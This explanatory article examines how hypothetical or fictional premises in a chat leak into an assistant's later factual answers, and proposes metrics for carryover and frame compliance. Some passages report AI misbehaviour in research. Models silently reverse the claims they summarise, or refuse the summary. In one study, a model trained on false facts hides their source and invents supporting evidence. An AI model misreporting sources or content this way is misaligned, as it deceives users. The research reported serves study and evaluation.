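# Keeping a conversation's hypothetical and fictional premises out of later factual answers

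## How a hypothetical premise reaches a later factual answer

A chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. People ask these assistants factual questions, but they also ask for stories, speeches for the losing side of a debate, and calculations based on assumptions that nobody holds. Both kinds of request often occur in the same conversation, and the invented material sometimes appears in a later answer that the user takes as information about the world.

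A user writes "suppose German motorways had a 100 km/h limit" and asks for help planning the 585 km drive from Munich to Berlin. Treating the limit as the average speed and ignoring breaks and traffic, the assistant calculates a drive of 5 hours 51 minutes and replies that a driver who leaves at 9:00 arrives at 14:51. Later, after questions about lunch and luggage, the user asks what the speed limit on German motorways is. Germany has no general motorway speed limit for cars, though signs impose one on particular stretches, and the advisory speed is 130 km/h. If the assistant answers "100 km/h", it has told the user something false, even though it was right to use that figure for the planning.

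### What the model reads at each turn

A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same from one message to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the application gives the model the conversation so far, and the model computes its reply from that text. The *context* is all the text the model reads when it produces a reply, including earlier turns and any notes the product inserts. The sentence about the 100 km/h limit therefore stays in the context after the user has stopped supposing that limit.

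The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the input as a list of messages (OpenAI, 2025). Each message has a content field, a role that identifies its source (OpenAI, an application developer, the user, the assistant or a software tool), and a few technical fields. No field records whether the writer meant the content as fact, fiction or supposition. The only indication is the wording, here the word "suppose", which may now be forty messages back.

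When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the product shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI noted that users may not know which parts are still available to the model. The message containing "suppose" could therefore be dropped while a later reply that treats the 100 km/h limit as settled remains.

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI also wanted a model that cannot easily tell a follow-up question from a change of subject to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, if that is plausible, and to consider cues such as the time between messages. This is the right default for most conversations, because a user who asks "and with an hour for lunch?" does not want to explain the drive again. But it also makes the model more likely to apply the premise to an ambiguous question. OpenAI wrote the rule for instructions, not for facts,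 but "Suppose the limit is 100" is partly an instruction, and a user who moves on to something else never cancels it.

### Premises, frames and the two errors

Here, a *premise* is a statement that the parties accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not anyone believes it. Its *frame* is the part of the conversation where it holds, such as a story, a thought experiment or a role-play. An *in-frame question* is about what holds given the premise, such as "when do I arrive?" while the plan is still under discussion. A *sincere question* is about what is true in the real world.

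The wording of a question often doesn't show whether it is about the real world or the hypothetical premise. "What's the speed limit?" could come from a user who wants to know German traffic law, or from one who has forgotten the number in the plan. The first needs to be told that there is no general limit, and the second needs the answer "100".

*Carryover* is the use of a premise, or of a conclusion drawn from it, in answer to a sincere question. Including conclusions matters in practice. If the user later tells a friend in Berlin to expect the car at 14:51, the friend is relying on the false limit even though no one mentioned a limit.

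The opposite error is *over-correction*, in which the assistant refuses, contradicts or drops a premise or conclusion it should keep. An assistant over-corrects if it declines to plan the drive because Germany has no such limit, or if it reverts to 130 km/h halfway through and gives an arrival time of 13:30. It also over-corrects if the user withdraws the limit and it discards the 585 km distance too, which never depended on the limit. A *retraction* withdraws a premise without asserting its opposite. For example, "Forget the 100 limit" withdraws a number without replacing it, so the assistant has to fall back on what it learned in training or can look up.

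A method that prevents carryover is of little use if it works by making the assistant bad at hypotheticals. For example, an assistant that refused to consider any hypothetical would never carry a premise into a later answer, but it also couldn't help with hypothetical questions.

### Sincere and performative assertion

A matching distinction applies to answers, which can be sincere or performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a statement that the speaker puts forward as true. A performative assertion is one that speaker and listener both understand is not being put forward as true, such as a line in a play or an argument made on request. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, credits Anthropic with the term "performative assertions" and applies it to playing devil's advocate or another character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues,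 2026), the document Mowshowitz discusses, sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models, and the company uses it in training.

Mowshowitz treats honesty as a nearly absolute rule. One of the few exceptions is speech that the parties have agreed may be false, as in the board game Diplomacy. On that view, the permission comes from the agreement and ends with it, so players who keep bluffing after the game ends are lying. The same reasoning applies to carryover. While the user and assistant plan the imaginary drive, "the limit is 100" is performative and misleads nobody. If the assistant repeats it when the user asks about the real limit, it is sincerely asserting something false.

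The motorway case also shows that much in-frame talk is less performative than it looks. "If the limit were 100 km/h, the drive would take at least 5.85 hours" is a sincere and true assertion because the sentence includes the premise. The problem begins when speakers drop the "if", as they normally do after the first mention.

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation of OpenAI's guidance around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Carryover fails that standard even though no one intends to deceive, while the in-frame answer of 14:51 meets it as long as the frame is clear to both sides.

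In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Any such rule has to distinguish users who believe a false premise from users who are only supposing it. The assistant should correct a user who asks why Germany introduced a 100 km/h speed limit, believing that it did, but should reason from the premise when a user asks what would happen if Germany introduced one. A model that challenges false premises without making this distinction will also correct users who are posing hypotheticals.

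### Three routes

The first route is the user's own words, which stay in the context. Later messages are usually more misleading than the first because they leave out the word that marked the premise as hypothetical. If the opening message contained "suppose" and a follow-up asks only "with the 100 limit, do we make it to Leipzig by one?", the follow-up read on its own looks like it came from someone who thinks the limit exists.

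The second route is through the model's own earlier replies, which it rereads like any other text. The assistant role doesn't prove that a model wrote a message, because developers can also place messages there. A reply such as "because of the 100 km/h limit, allow 5 hours 51 minutes" states the premise as if it were a fact, and each further answer within the hypothetical adds another such statement. Models also tend to copy errors from their own replies, so this route does more than repeat the first. A reply can also carry the premise without mentioning it. For example, an arrival time of "14:51" depends on the assumed speed but doesn't show it.

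Both of these routes close when the user opens a new chat, or when the developer puts the question to the model in a *fresh context*, one that leaves out the earlier conversation. The third route, *memory*, stays open. In assistant products, memory means notes about the user or past chats that the product stores and inserts into later conversations. A program that summarises the planning session in one line might write "user drives Munich–Berlin at 100 km/h, arrives 14:51". In a conversation two months later, that note is all the model has from the session, so it can't check the note against the earlier messages. The user may not know the note exists.

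OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec gives guidance on this under the heading "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises it as saying that a model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against risks such as staleness and misreading. The model should not turn a request from one situation into a standing preference unless the user wants that, and it should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. The last two points apply to the motorway note, but it would help more to mark that the user was only supposing. The user did say "100 km/h", so a record that separates statement from inference could still file the figure as something the user said.

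Guidance of this kind describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions and found several new pages on the use of context, but judged the two documents similar in philosophy and practice.

### How far accumulated context moves a model's answers

Earlier text can influence a model's later answers because of the way the model works. The broadest measurement of how strongly it does so comes from work on opinions, not hypotheticals. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them do something that filled up the context, and then asked the same question again.

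They define a *stated belief* as the response *y* that a model gives to a question *x* about what it believes. No claim about inner conviction comes with the term. A belief shift is then a change in the distribution of responses once a context *c* has accumulated:

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty context, so the left-hand side is the answer in a fresh context. The definition for *behaviour* is the same, with an action *a* in place of *y*. The model carries out a task by choosing among software tools, and a second model (GPT-5-mini) judges which position each choice implies.

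Geng and colleagues filled the context in four ways. In the debate task, two models took opposite sides of a topic and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with an assigned technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. These two tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries on which models disagreed about whether to comply. In the reading task, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words, and in the research task, it searched the web for material itself. Before and after each of these two tasks, the model answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated belief changed, followed by the percentage in which the behaviour changed. The persuasion column covers only the technique of supplying facts.

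| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
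| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The shifts in debate are large, and not only because answers near the midpoint crossed it. When the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its starting side, and Claude 4 Sonnet moved 19.1. Inconsistency between two askings doesn't explain much of this, at least for GPT-5 on the survey questions, where only 1.7 percent of its answers changed after research. In the persuasion runs, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew.

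In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took a subset of texts and questions, blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topic, and had the models read what remained. The shifts in the models' answers did not disappear or consistently shrink. With the 200 closest sentences removed, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90 percent of cases after reading conservative texts, compared with 6.7 percent for DeepSeek V3.1. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing affects the answers more than any particular statement in it, though they concede that their similarity measure is only a rough guide to which sentences matter. If the finding holds for hypotheticals, deleting the one message that contains "suppose" will not always remove the premise's influence.

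Whether it does hold is an open question. None of the four tasks involved a supposition or a story, and Geng and colleagues list creative writing among the uses they did not examine. The debate task comes closest, because the models argued sides at the experimenters' request, but its design does not separate the effect of a model's own arguments from the effect of its opponent's. Most of the questions were also about values or policy. A model may reasonably change its answer to such a question after hearing a good argument, but discussion does not change a fact such as the German speed limit. A fact that the model learned well in training could also be much harder to shift than its view of a moral dilemma. The models tested are also old; OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

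The definition is hard to apply to premises because it counts every change between the fresh answer and the later one, even when the change is correct. If the user had asked "what's the limit?" to be reminded of the number in the plan, the model should have changed its answer from "none" to "100 km/h", and keeping the answer at "none" would have been wrong.

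## Measuring carryover without penalising legitimate hypotheticals

A count of changed answers cannot show whether a remedy for carryover works, because a changed answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. Published figures on how models treat false text are ambiguous in the same way. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a paper on texts that contradict what a model learned in training, cites an experiment in which models followed a fluent false passage 96 percent of the time. That rate would be good for in-frame questions and very bad for sincere ones.

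A remedy for carryover needs one score for factual questions and another for questions asked within the hypothetical. If only leaks were counted, a model that always answered from its own knowledge would get a perfect score, even though it ignored the premise when it should have used it.

### The two measures

An answer follows the premise if it is correct under the premise but wrong about the real world. "100 km/h" is one example, and "14:51" is another when the user is asking about tomorrow's actual drive.

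*Carryover*, as a measure, is the share of sincere questions that the model answers according to the premise after a frame, minus the same share with no frame. *Frame compliance* is the share of in-frame questions that it answers according to the premise. Let *h* be an answer that follows the premise, *s* a sincere question, *f* an in-frame question, *c* a context that contains the frame and *c₀* one that doesn't. Then:

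carryover = p(h | s, c) − p(h | s, c₀)

frame compliance = p(h | f, c)

The aim is 0 percent carryover and 100 percent compliance. A model that always answers from its training scores 0 on both, while one that always answers from whatever it last read scores close to 100 percent on both.

The subtraction corrects for cases where a model gives the premise's answer without having been shown the premise. If the premise is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a weak model may say "Sydney" even in an empty chat, where the hypothetical can't have caused the error.

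A good control for a conversation containing a hypothetical is one of the same length on the same subject without the supposition, such as a drive planned under the real rules. Some of the errors that follow a hypothetical could come from having any earlier conversation in the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on questions that six models could answer correctly without any accompanying text. When the researchers added a text, the models disregarded the trained answer in over 60 percent of cases, whether or not the text was relevant. Testing with an empty context as well would show how much of the change comes from the conversation and how much from the premise.

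*HealthContradict* (2025) offers a precedent from medical question answering for measuring two error rates separately. It compares a model's answers with no document, with a correct document and with an incorrect one. The first rate is the share of initially wrong answers that stay wrong after the model reads a correct document. The second is the share of initially right answers that turn wrong after it reads an incorrect one. Every question there calls for the true answer, so following an incorrect document is always a mistake. A test for carryover also needs in-frame questions, where following the hypothetical's false statement is correct.

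### Building the test

Each item consists of one premise, one conversation that uses it, and three alternative final messages. For the motorway case they might be:

- Sincere: "A friend from Canada will be driving here next month. What's the general speed limit on German motorways?"
- In-frame: "Under the limit we assumed, when do we arrive if we leave at ten?"
- Ambiguous: "What's the speed limit?"

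The earlier conversation is identical in all three versions, so any difference between the answers comes from the final message. The tester puts each message to a separate copy of the conversation, because an answer to the sincere question would put the facts into the conversation before the in-frame one. Some of the sincere questions should be about conclusions, such as when a friend in Berlin should expect the car tomorrow, because a model may state the law correctly and still answer 14:51.

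Ambiguous questions belong in neither measure, since they have no single right answer. It is still worth recording whether the model answers within the premise, answers about the real world, gives both answers or asks which the user meant. Refusals and "I don't know" also need a separate count, because a model that declined every sincere question would show no carryover without fixing the problem.

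A model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a leak once and a correct answer the next time. The tester should ask each question several times, average the results for that question, and then average across questions. Ten answers about the motorway limit are weak evidence of how the model handles a premise from chemistry, and treating them as ten independent results would overstate the test's precision.

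Tests of related problems take similar precautions. For example, PersistBench, a benchmark for assistants' memory, includes a control set of memories that the model should use. Frame compliance also does not detect one form of over-correction, where a user withdraws the 100 km/h limit and the assistant drops the 585 km as well. Detecting this requires paired cases in which an answer should either stay the same or change, like those researchers use to train models on withdrawn premises.

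### An invented comparison of two remedies

The figures in this example are invented. A tester has 200 sincere questions, 200 in-frame questions, and 200 ambiguous ones that are excluded from the calculation. In the control conversations, 4 of the 200 answers to sincere questions match the premise by accident, and this number is assumed to stay the same under either remedy.

| | Sincere answers that follow the premise | Carryover | In-frame answers that follow the premise | Frame compliance |
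|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60 of 200 | 28 points | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Remedy A | 10 of 200 | 3 points | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Remedy B | 24 of 200 | 10 points | 176 of 200 | 88% |

Remedy A clearly has the least carryover, but doing nothing gives the best compliance, so a developer's choice should depend on how much harm each error does. Let *L* be the harm from a leak and *F* the harm from a failed in-frame answer. The total harm is then 10*L* + 80*F* with remedy A and 24*L* + 24*F* with remedy B. These are equal when 14*L* = 56*F*, or *L* = 4*F*, so A is better if a leak is more than four times as harmful as a failed in-frame answer, and B is better if it is less. With no remedy, the total is 60*L* + 20*F*, which is lower than B's only if a leak is less than a ninth as harmful as a failed in-frame answer.

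A service for novelists would probably choose B, because its users lose a lot when the assistant keeps breaking out of the story and they seldom rely on it for facts. A service where nurses work through imaginary cases and then ask about real doses might well accept A, at least until a better option was available.

The break-even point also depends on the mix of questions people ask. If users ask three in-frame questions for every sincere one, remedy A spoils three times as many answers for the same number of prevented leaks, and a leak has to be twelve times as bad as a spoiled answer before A is worth using. Combining both kinds of question into one accuracy score still involves this judgement, because it treats both errors as equally bad and uses whatever mix of questions the test happened to contain.

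Even with 200 questions, the 7-point difference in carryover between the remedies has a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 12 points, assuming the answers are independent. The 28-point difference in compliance has an interval of roughly 20 to 36 points. The tester can be confident that A interferes with legitimate hypotheticals, but much less confident about how much extra carryover it prevents.

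### How well models reason from false premises

The 90 percent compliance in the example may be too high. Kumaraguru (2026) gives a simple case in *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals*. If every pig is an animal and every animal is a bird, then every pig is a bird. The argument is valid, but models tend to reject it because its conclusion is false. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

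In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built CounterLogic, a benchmark that separates whether an argument is valid from whether its conclusion is true. It has 1,800 problems, 200 for each of nine logical forms. The researchers started from nested categories, such as Siamese cats within cats within felines, and reversed the order in half of them. Half the arguments are valid, and within each form half agree with real-world knowledge and half conflict with it. The instructions told the models to judge only whether the conclusion followed, regardless of whether the premises were true, so unclear instructions would not explain a model answering from its own knowledge.

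Joishy and colleagues ran 11 models on CounterLogic and five other datasets. Average accuracy was 72 percent when the conclusion agreed with the models' knowledge and 58 percent when it conflicted, a drop of 14 points. (The first version of the paper, *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (2025), gave the average drop as 27 percent.)

The gap behind that average varied widely between datasets. On CounterLogic's own valid arguments, the models averaged about 76 and 71 percent, a gap of about four points, while on a set of classical syllogisms the gap was 27. Only these two datasets have proper labels for what conflicts with common knowledge. For the rest, Joishy and colleagues used the models' own judgements as labels, which in one dataset left about fifteen conflicting cases for every agreeing one. Logical form also mattered a great deal. "If A then B; A;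 therefore B" caused little trouble, but "A or B; not A; therefore B" produced a gap of about 32 points.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones reason much better. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, already showed signs of improvement, scoring 89.7 percent on both kinds of syllogism. But on longer narrative problems, its score still dropped from 90.9 to 76.1 percent.

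Joishy and colleagues also tried a remedy called Flag & Reason. The model first answers yes or no to whether the conclusion is factually correct, then receives the logic problem in a second message. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting both requests into one message did not help. The small Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the two-message method, falling from 95.5 to 84.1 percent on the syllogisms.

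The result is encouraging because it suggests that a model can state the facts and reason from a false premise in the same conversation, and that stating the facts first may improve the reasoning. It is not evidence about carryover, because the factual question came before the premises and was not asked again afterwards.

Most everyday hypotheticals require real-world knowledge as well as logic. To plan the drive, the assistant has to combine the invented limit with the real distance. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) tested this on multi-step problems, and the models often used only what they already knew. Further training on such problems often damaged the models' stored knowledge, which would show up as wrong answers to sincere questions. This is a good reason to report both measures after any training remedy.

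A model may fail an in-frame question because the problem is too hard, rather than because it resisted the premise. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) posed formal questions about cause and effect, some with nonsense names that leave little real-world knowledge to interfere, and most models did about as well as random guessing. Asking a matching version of each question with a true premise helps to separate the two causes. If the model can work out an arrival time at the real advisory speed of 130 km/h, the arithmetic isn't why it failed at the hypothetical speed.

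*MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual and fictitious versions of the same task. Models more often got the factual version right and the fictitious one wrong than the reverse. The experiment does not establish that they failed by copying the real-world answer. Results were mixed on how well models declined questions that the document could not answer, with a weak hint that they guessed more often in the factual version.

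### When models correct a text they should report

Models can also fail to keep to a premise they understand. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents in one sentence each. The documents came in 940 pairs, identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. In one pair, a large study concludes in one document that the Earth orbits the Sun, and in the other that the Sun orbits the Earth. A faithful summary reports the claim as the document states it, though the model may add a separate note that the claim is wrong. Another model judged whether the summaries were faithful, and its verdicts matched the majority of five human raters in all 100 sampled cases.

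All 22 model versions were less faithful to the claims they rejected, by 3.8 to 32.3 points. The table gives the percentage of faithful summaries for seven of them. The last column gives the results when the prompt included an added instruction to report only what the document states.

| Model | Claim the model accepts | Claim the model rejects | Rejected claim, with extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
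| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5 | 85.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

Some models changed the claim without telling the reader. On documents with health misinformation, false science or social stereotypes, one version of the open model Tulu 3 70B reported the opposite of the source in 46.9 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet did so in 1.3 percent and refused outright in 46.6 percent. The headline measure counts both responses the same way, though a user can see a refusal and look elsewhere.

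In all five open model families, the larger model had the larger gap. Zahraei and colleagues trace much of the gap to the training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When they repeated that stage for one model with faithful summaries marked as better, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, but they did not measure the effect on the model's safety or other abilities. So one kind of compliance failure may be becoming rarer while the other becomes more common. Better reasoning should help with pigs and birds, but a model with firmer knowledge and more safety training may be less willing to leave a false claim alone.

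Asking the models to think step by step often reduced their faithfulness. Claude Sonnet's fell to 10.3 percent for rejected claims and 42.4 percent for accepted ones. It often described the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment, although nothing in the request suggested that. A test that checks only for leaks would not detect when an assistant invents such a frame.

Summarising a document differs from supposing something, and Zahraei and colleagues did not test dialogue. Many of their claims are also offensive or dangerous, unlike an imaginary speed limit. Their factual and mathematical documents are closer to ordinary hypotheticals, and for these the gap was smaller for GPT-4o, at 15.7 points, but still 32.7 for Claude Sonnet. In another version, the models had to use only the document to say what the study concluded. This is close to an in-frame question, and the gaps over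 all documents were 24.0 points for GPT-4o, 29.2 for Claude Sonnet and 4.4 for DeepSeek-V3.

The extra instruction raised faithfulness in ten of the fifteen models that received it, left one unchanged and lowered it in four, most of all in Gemma 3 12B. Without the instruction, Gemma had often restated the claim in documents about social groups and then added a separate disclaimer, which counted as faithful. With the instruction not to add its own "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", the disclaimers disappeared, but the model did not report the claims without them, and its faithfulness on these documents fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent.

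Trying to prevent carryover by telling the assistant to stay inside the hypothetical and add nothing could do the same damage. Testers can also encourage this mistake if they mark down every answer within the hypothetical that mentions the real world. An answer such as "You'd arrive at 14:51 under your assumed limit; in reality Germany has no general one" should count as compliant, because it answers the question and keeps the premise.

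## Labelling what is supposed, fictional or real

The easiest remedy for carryover is to state what is supposed and what is real. This needs no new software or training, and a user can do it mid-conversation. The premise stays in the context, so the model can still use it to answer questions about the hypothetical or story. But models often understand the label without applying it.

### Four kinds of label

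A user can open and close the frame explicitly. "For this plan only, suppose German motorways had a 100 km/h limit" opens it, and "That's the end of the imaginary trip; from here on I'm asking about real roads" closes it. The closing sentence helps because it is near the next question. Unlike a retraction, it keeps the premise available, so the user can return to it by writing "back to the imaginary trip". Most people probably won't close a frame explicitly, because they leave a hypothetical by changing the subject.

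The model can also label its own statements. For example, it can write "Under the limit you assumed, you'd arrive at 14:51" instead of "You'll arrive at 14:51", so that the sentence stays true wherever someone copies it. These labels keep the model's earlier replies from making the premise look like a fact, and a program that summarises the chat can preserve them. They add a few words to each answer. They are more disruptive in fiction, where a novelist doesn't want a detective to say "in this story" before every clue, so there the label belongs before or after the scene.

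A developer can put a standing instruction in the system message, the text an application places before the user's messages. For a travel assistant, it might read: "Users may ask you to suppose things that aren't true. Use the supposition for questions about the supposed situation. For questions about the real world, answer from what you know or can look up. If you can't tell which the user means, give both answers."

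The last kind is a reasoning step in which the model changes the premise and checks whether its answer changes too. Suppose the user asks when a friend in Berlin should really expect the car tomorrow, and the model's draft answer is 14:51. The model recalculates with a supposed limit of 160 km/h and gets 12:39. The answer therefore depends on the premise, although the question never mentioned a speed limit. "Is there a general limit on German motorways?" should get the answer "no" under either supposition. This check can catch conclusions that a label on the original sentence would miss. It can't tell whether the dependence is a mistake, because the answer to the in-frame question "when do we arrive?" also changes from 14:51 to 12:39, as it should.

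### Explicit stories and unmarked role-play

Some evidence that explicit framing matters comes from measuring a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A *probe* is a small statistical classifier that researchers train to read one property from those numbers.

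To build a probe for factuality, Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by either "Yes" or "No". The probe learned to separate the factual answers from the false ones. They summarised how well it did so as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's factuality score, *a⁺* is the factual answer to question *q*, *a⁻* is the false one, and the sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the false answers do. If the question is "Do German motorways have a general limit of 100 km/h?", then *a⁺* is "No". A planning session that raised the score of "Yes" would lower the margin.

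The first test was a short script in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers. The margin on general science questions turned negative, and Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. This is high frame compliance rather than carryover, because the instruction was still in force and the model was doing what the user had asked when it reversed 88 percent of its answers.

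The result suggested that the probe might have been tracking the answer expected of the model instead of the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a pattern that followed the truth in both. They used it on two longer conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. The other was a role-play in which the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

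Even with the stronger probe, the margin turned negative for questions on each conversation's own topic, but it mostly stayed positive for general facts. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. The table gives Gemma's accuracy in percent.

| Questions about | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
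| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

The shift was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the representations swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model playing a role, not changing what it knows. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion one showed little change, so larger models were not steadier.

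Science-fiction stories that the assistant wrote at the user's request had a much smaller effect. The representations hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious, but still far less than after the conversations.

The explicit request for fiction may explain the difference, but there were only two stories and a handful of conversations, and they differed in more than the label. In the conversations the assistant made strange claims in its own voice, while in the stories it narrated events. Lampinen and colleagues also report probe results for the stories but no accuracy figures. An imaginary drive falls somewhere between the two. The user labels it at the start, as with a story, but the assistant then speaks in its own voice about arrival times and lunch stops.

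Gemma got the test questions without being told that the role-play was over, so it may have given some of its wrong answers about chakras in character. The experiment that came closest to testing a closing marker added one exchange to the chakra conversation. The user said that the model had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review its responses, and the scripted reply criticised those responses. The margin moved a long way back towards the factual answers but did not become positive. The margin for general facts also shrank, although accuracy on them stayed at 94.8 percent. A plain "the role-play is over" has not been tested, and might have less effect because it is milder than this exchange.

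### Characters that a developer assigns

A system message that assigns a character is a much stronger opening marker than the word "suppose". In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how such a message affects a model's internal representation of truth. Their 15 main characters were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin in about 1882, and types of people from particular periods. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether carries light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

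With the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the assigned character in every reply the researchers sampled. Probe scores for the character's false beliefs rose relative to those for the matched falsehoods for all 15 characters, but the shift was small and didn't bring them into the range of true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes the model's output with little change in what it represents as true.

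They also wrote a false belief into the model's side of the conversation and then challenged it by asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A version of Llama with extra training on in-character answers stood by the character's false beliefs only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for true statements from the same period. It often retracted the belief while continuing to speak as the character. This is reassuring about the model's grasp of the facts, but it is poor acting, since Darwin in 1882 had no reason to give up the aether because someone said that experts disagree. Retracting false beliefs this readily makes them less likely to carry over into later factual answers, though it can be an over-correction within the role-play.

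The two probe studies seem to conflict, since the chakra conversation reversed Gemma's representations and the Darwin prompt barely changed Llama's. But the studies differ in model, topic and framing. The Darwin prompt names the character at the start, whereas the chakra conversation drifts into its claims over many turns. An explicit frame may keep the model's representations of the facts from changing, but a direct test would need the same claims with and without the frame. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the role-play going throughout, so they didn't measure how the model would answer a sincere question after it ended.

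### Labels that models add themselves

Some models attach a source to a doubtful claim without being told to. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) noticed this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* while trying to cause carryover rather than prevent it. They wanted a model to believe any false statement a tester placed under a "facts" tag in the system message, so that safety researchers could study how it behaves when it holds that belief. One such statement was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas.

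On simple questions, the small open model Qwen3-8B used the false fact as its own knowledge only 9 percent of the time. When it did use the fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Like the phrase "under the limit you assumed", this shows the reader that the claim came from the conversation.

After Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about ten thousand other false facts, it mostly stopped labelling the source of new ones and used them as its own knowledge 86 percent of the time. It sometimes invented supporting evidence and dismissed the true account as outdated. They then added a stage that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, which made source labels rarer still. They note that this stage may have taught the model to omit the source without strengthening its belief in the fact.

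A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a claim came from the model's own knowledge. A developer could also remove these labels by accident, for instance by training an assistant to avoid phrases like "according to the information provided" because users find them clumsy. Sutradhar and Roger counted mentions in the model's reasoning as well as in its final answer, so some of the labels in their data may have appeared only in the reasoning, which many products hide from the user.

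### Understanding a label and applying it

The most detailed comparison of label wordings comes from computer-game dialogue. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes in which the model plays a character who can't hear, see or understand something the model can read. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character knows no Spanish, so when a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character shouldn't know.

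The leak runs in the opposite direction from carryover, since here information about the scene gets into the speech of a character who shouldn't have it. But the model similarly has to avoid using some of the text in its context, and a label marks which text is off limits. Zhang's scoring also resembles the carryover measure. Each scene has a twin with a different hidden fact, and mentioning the twin's fact lowers the score, which cancels out lucky guesses. Separate control scenes, in which the character can understand the speech, show whether a label also suppresses permitted information.

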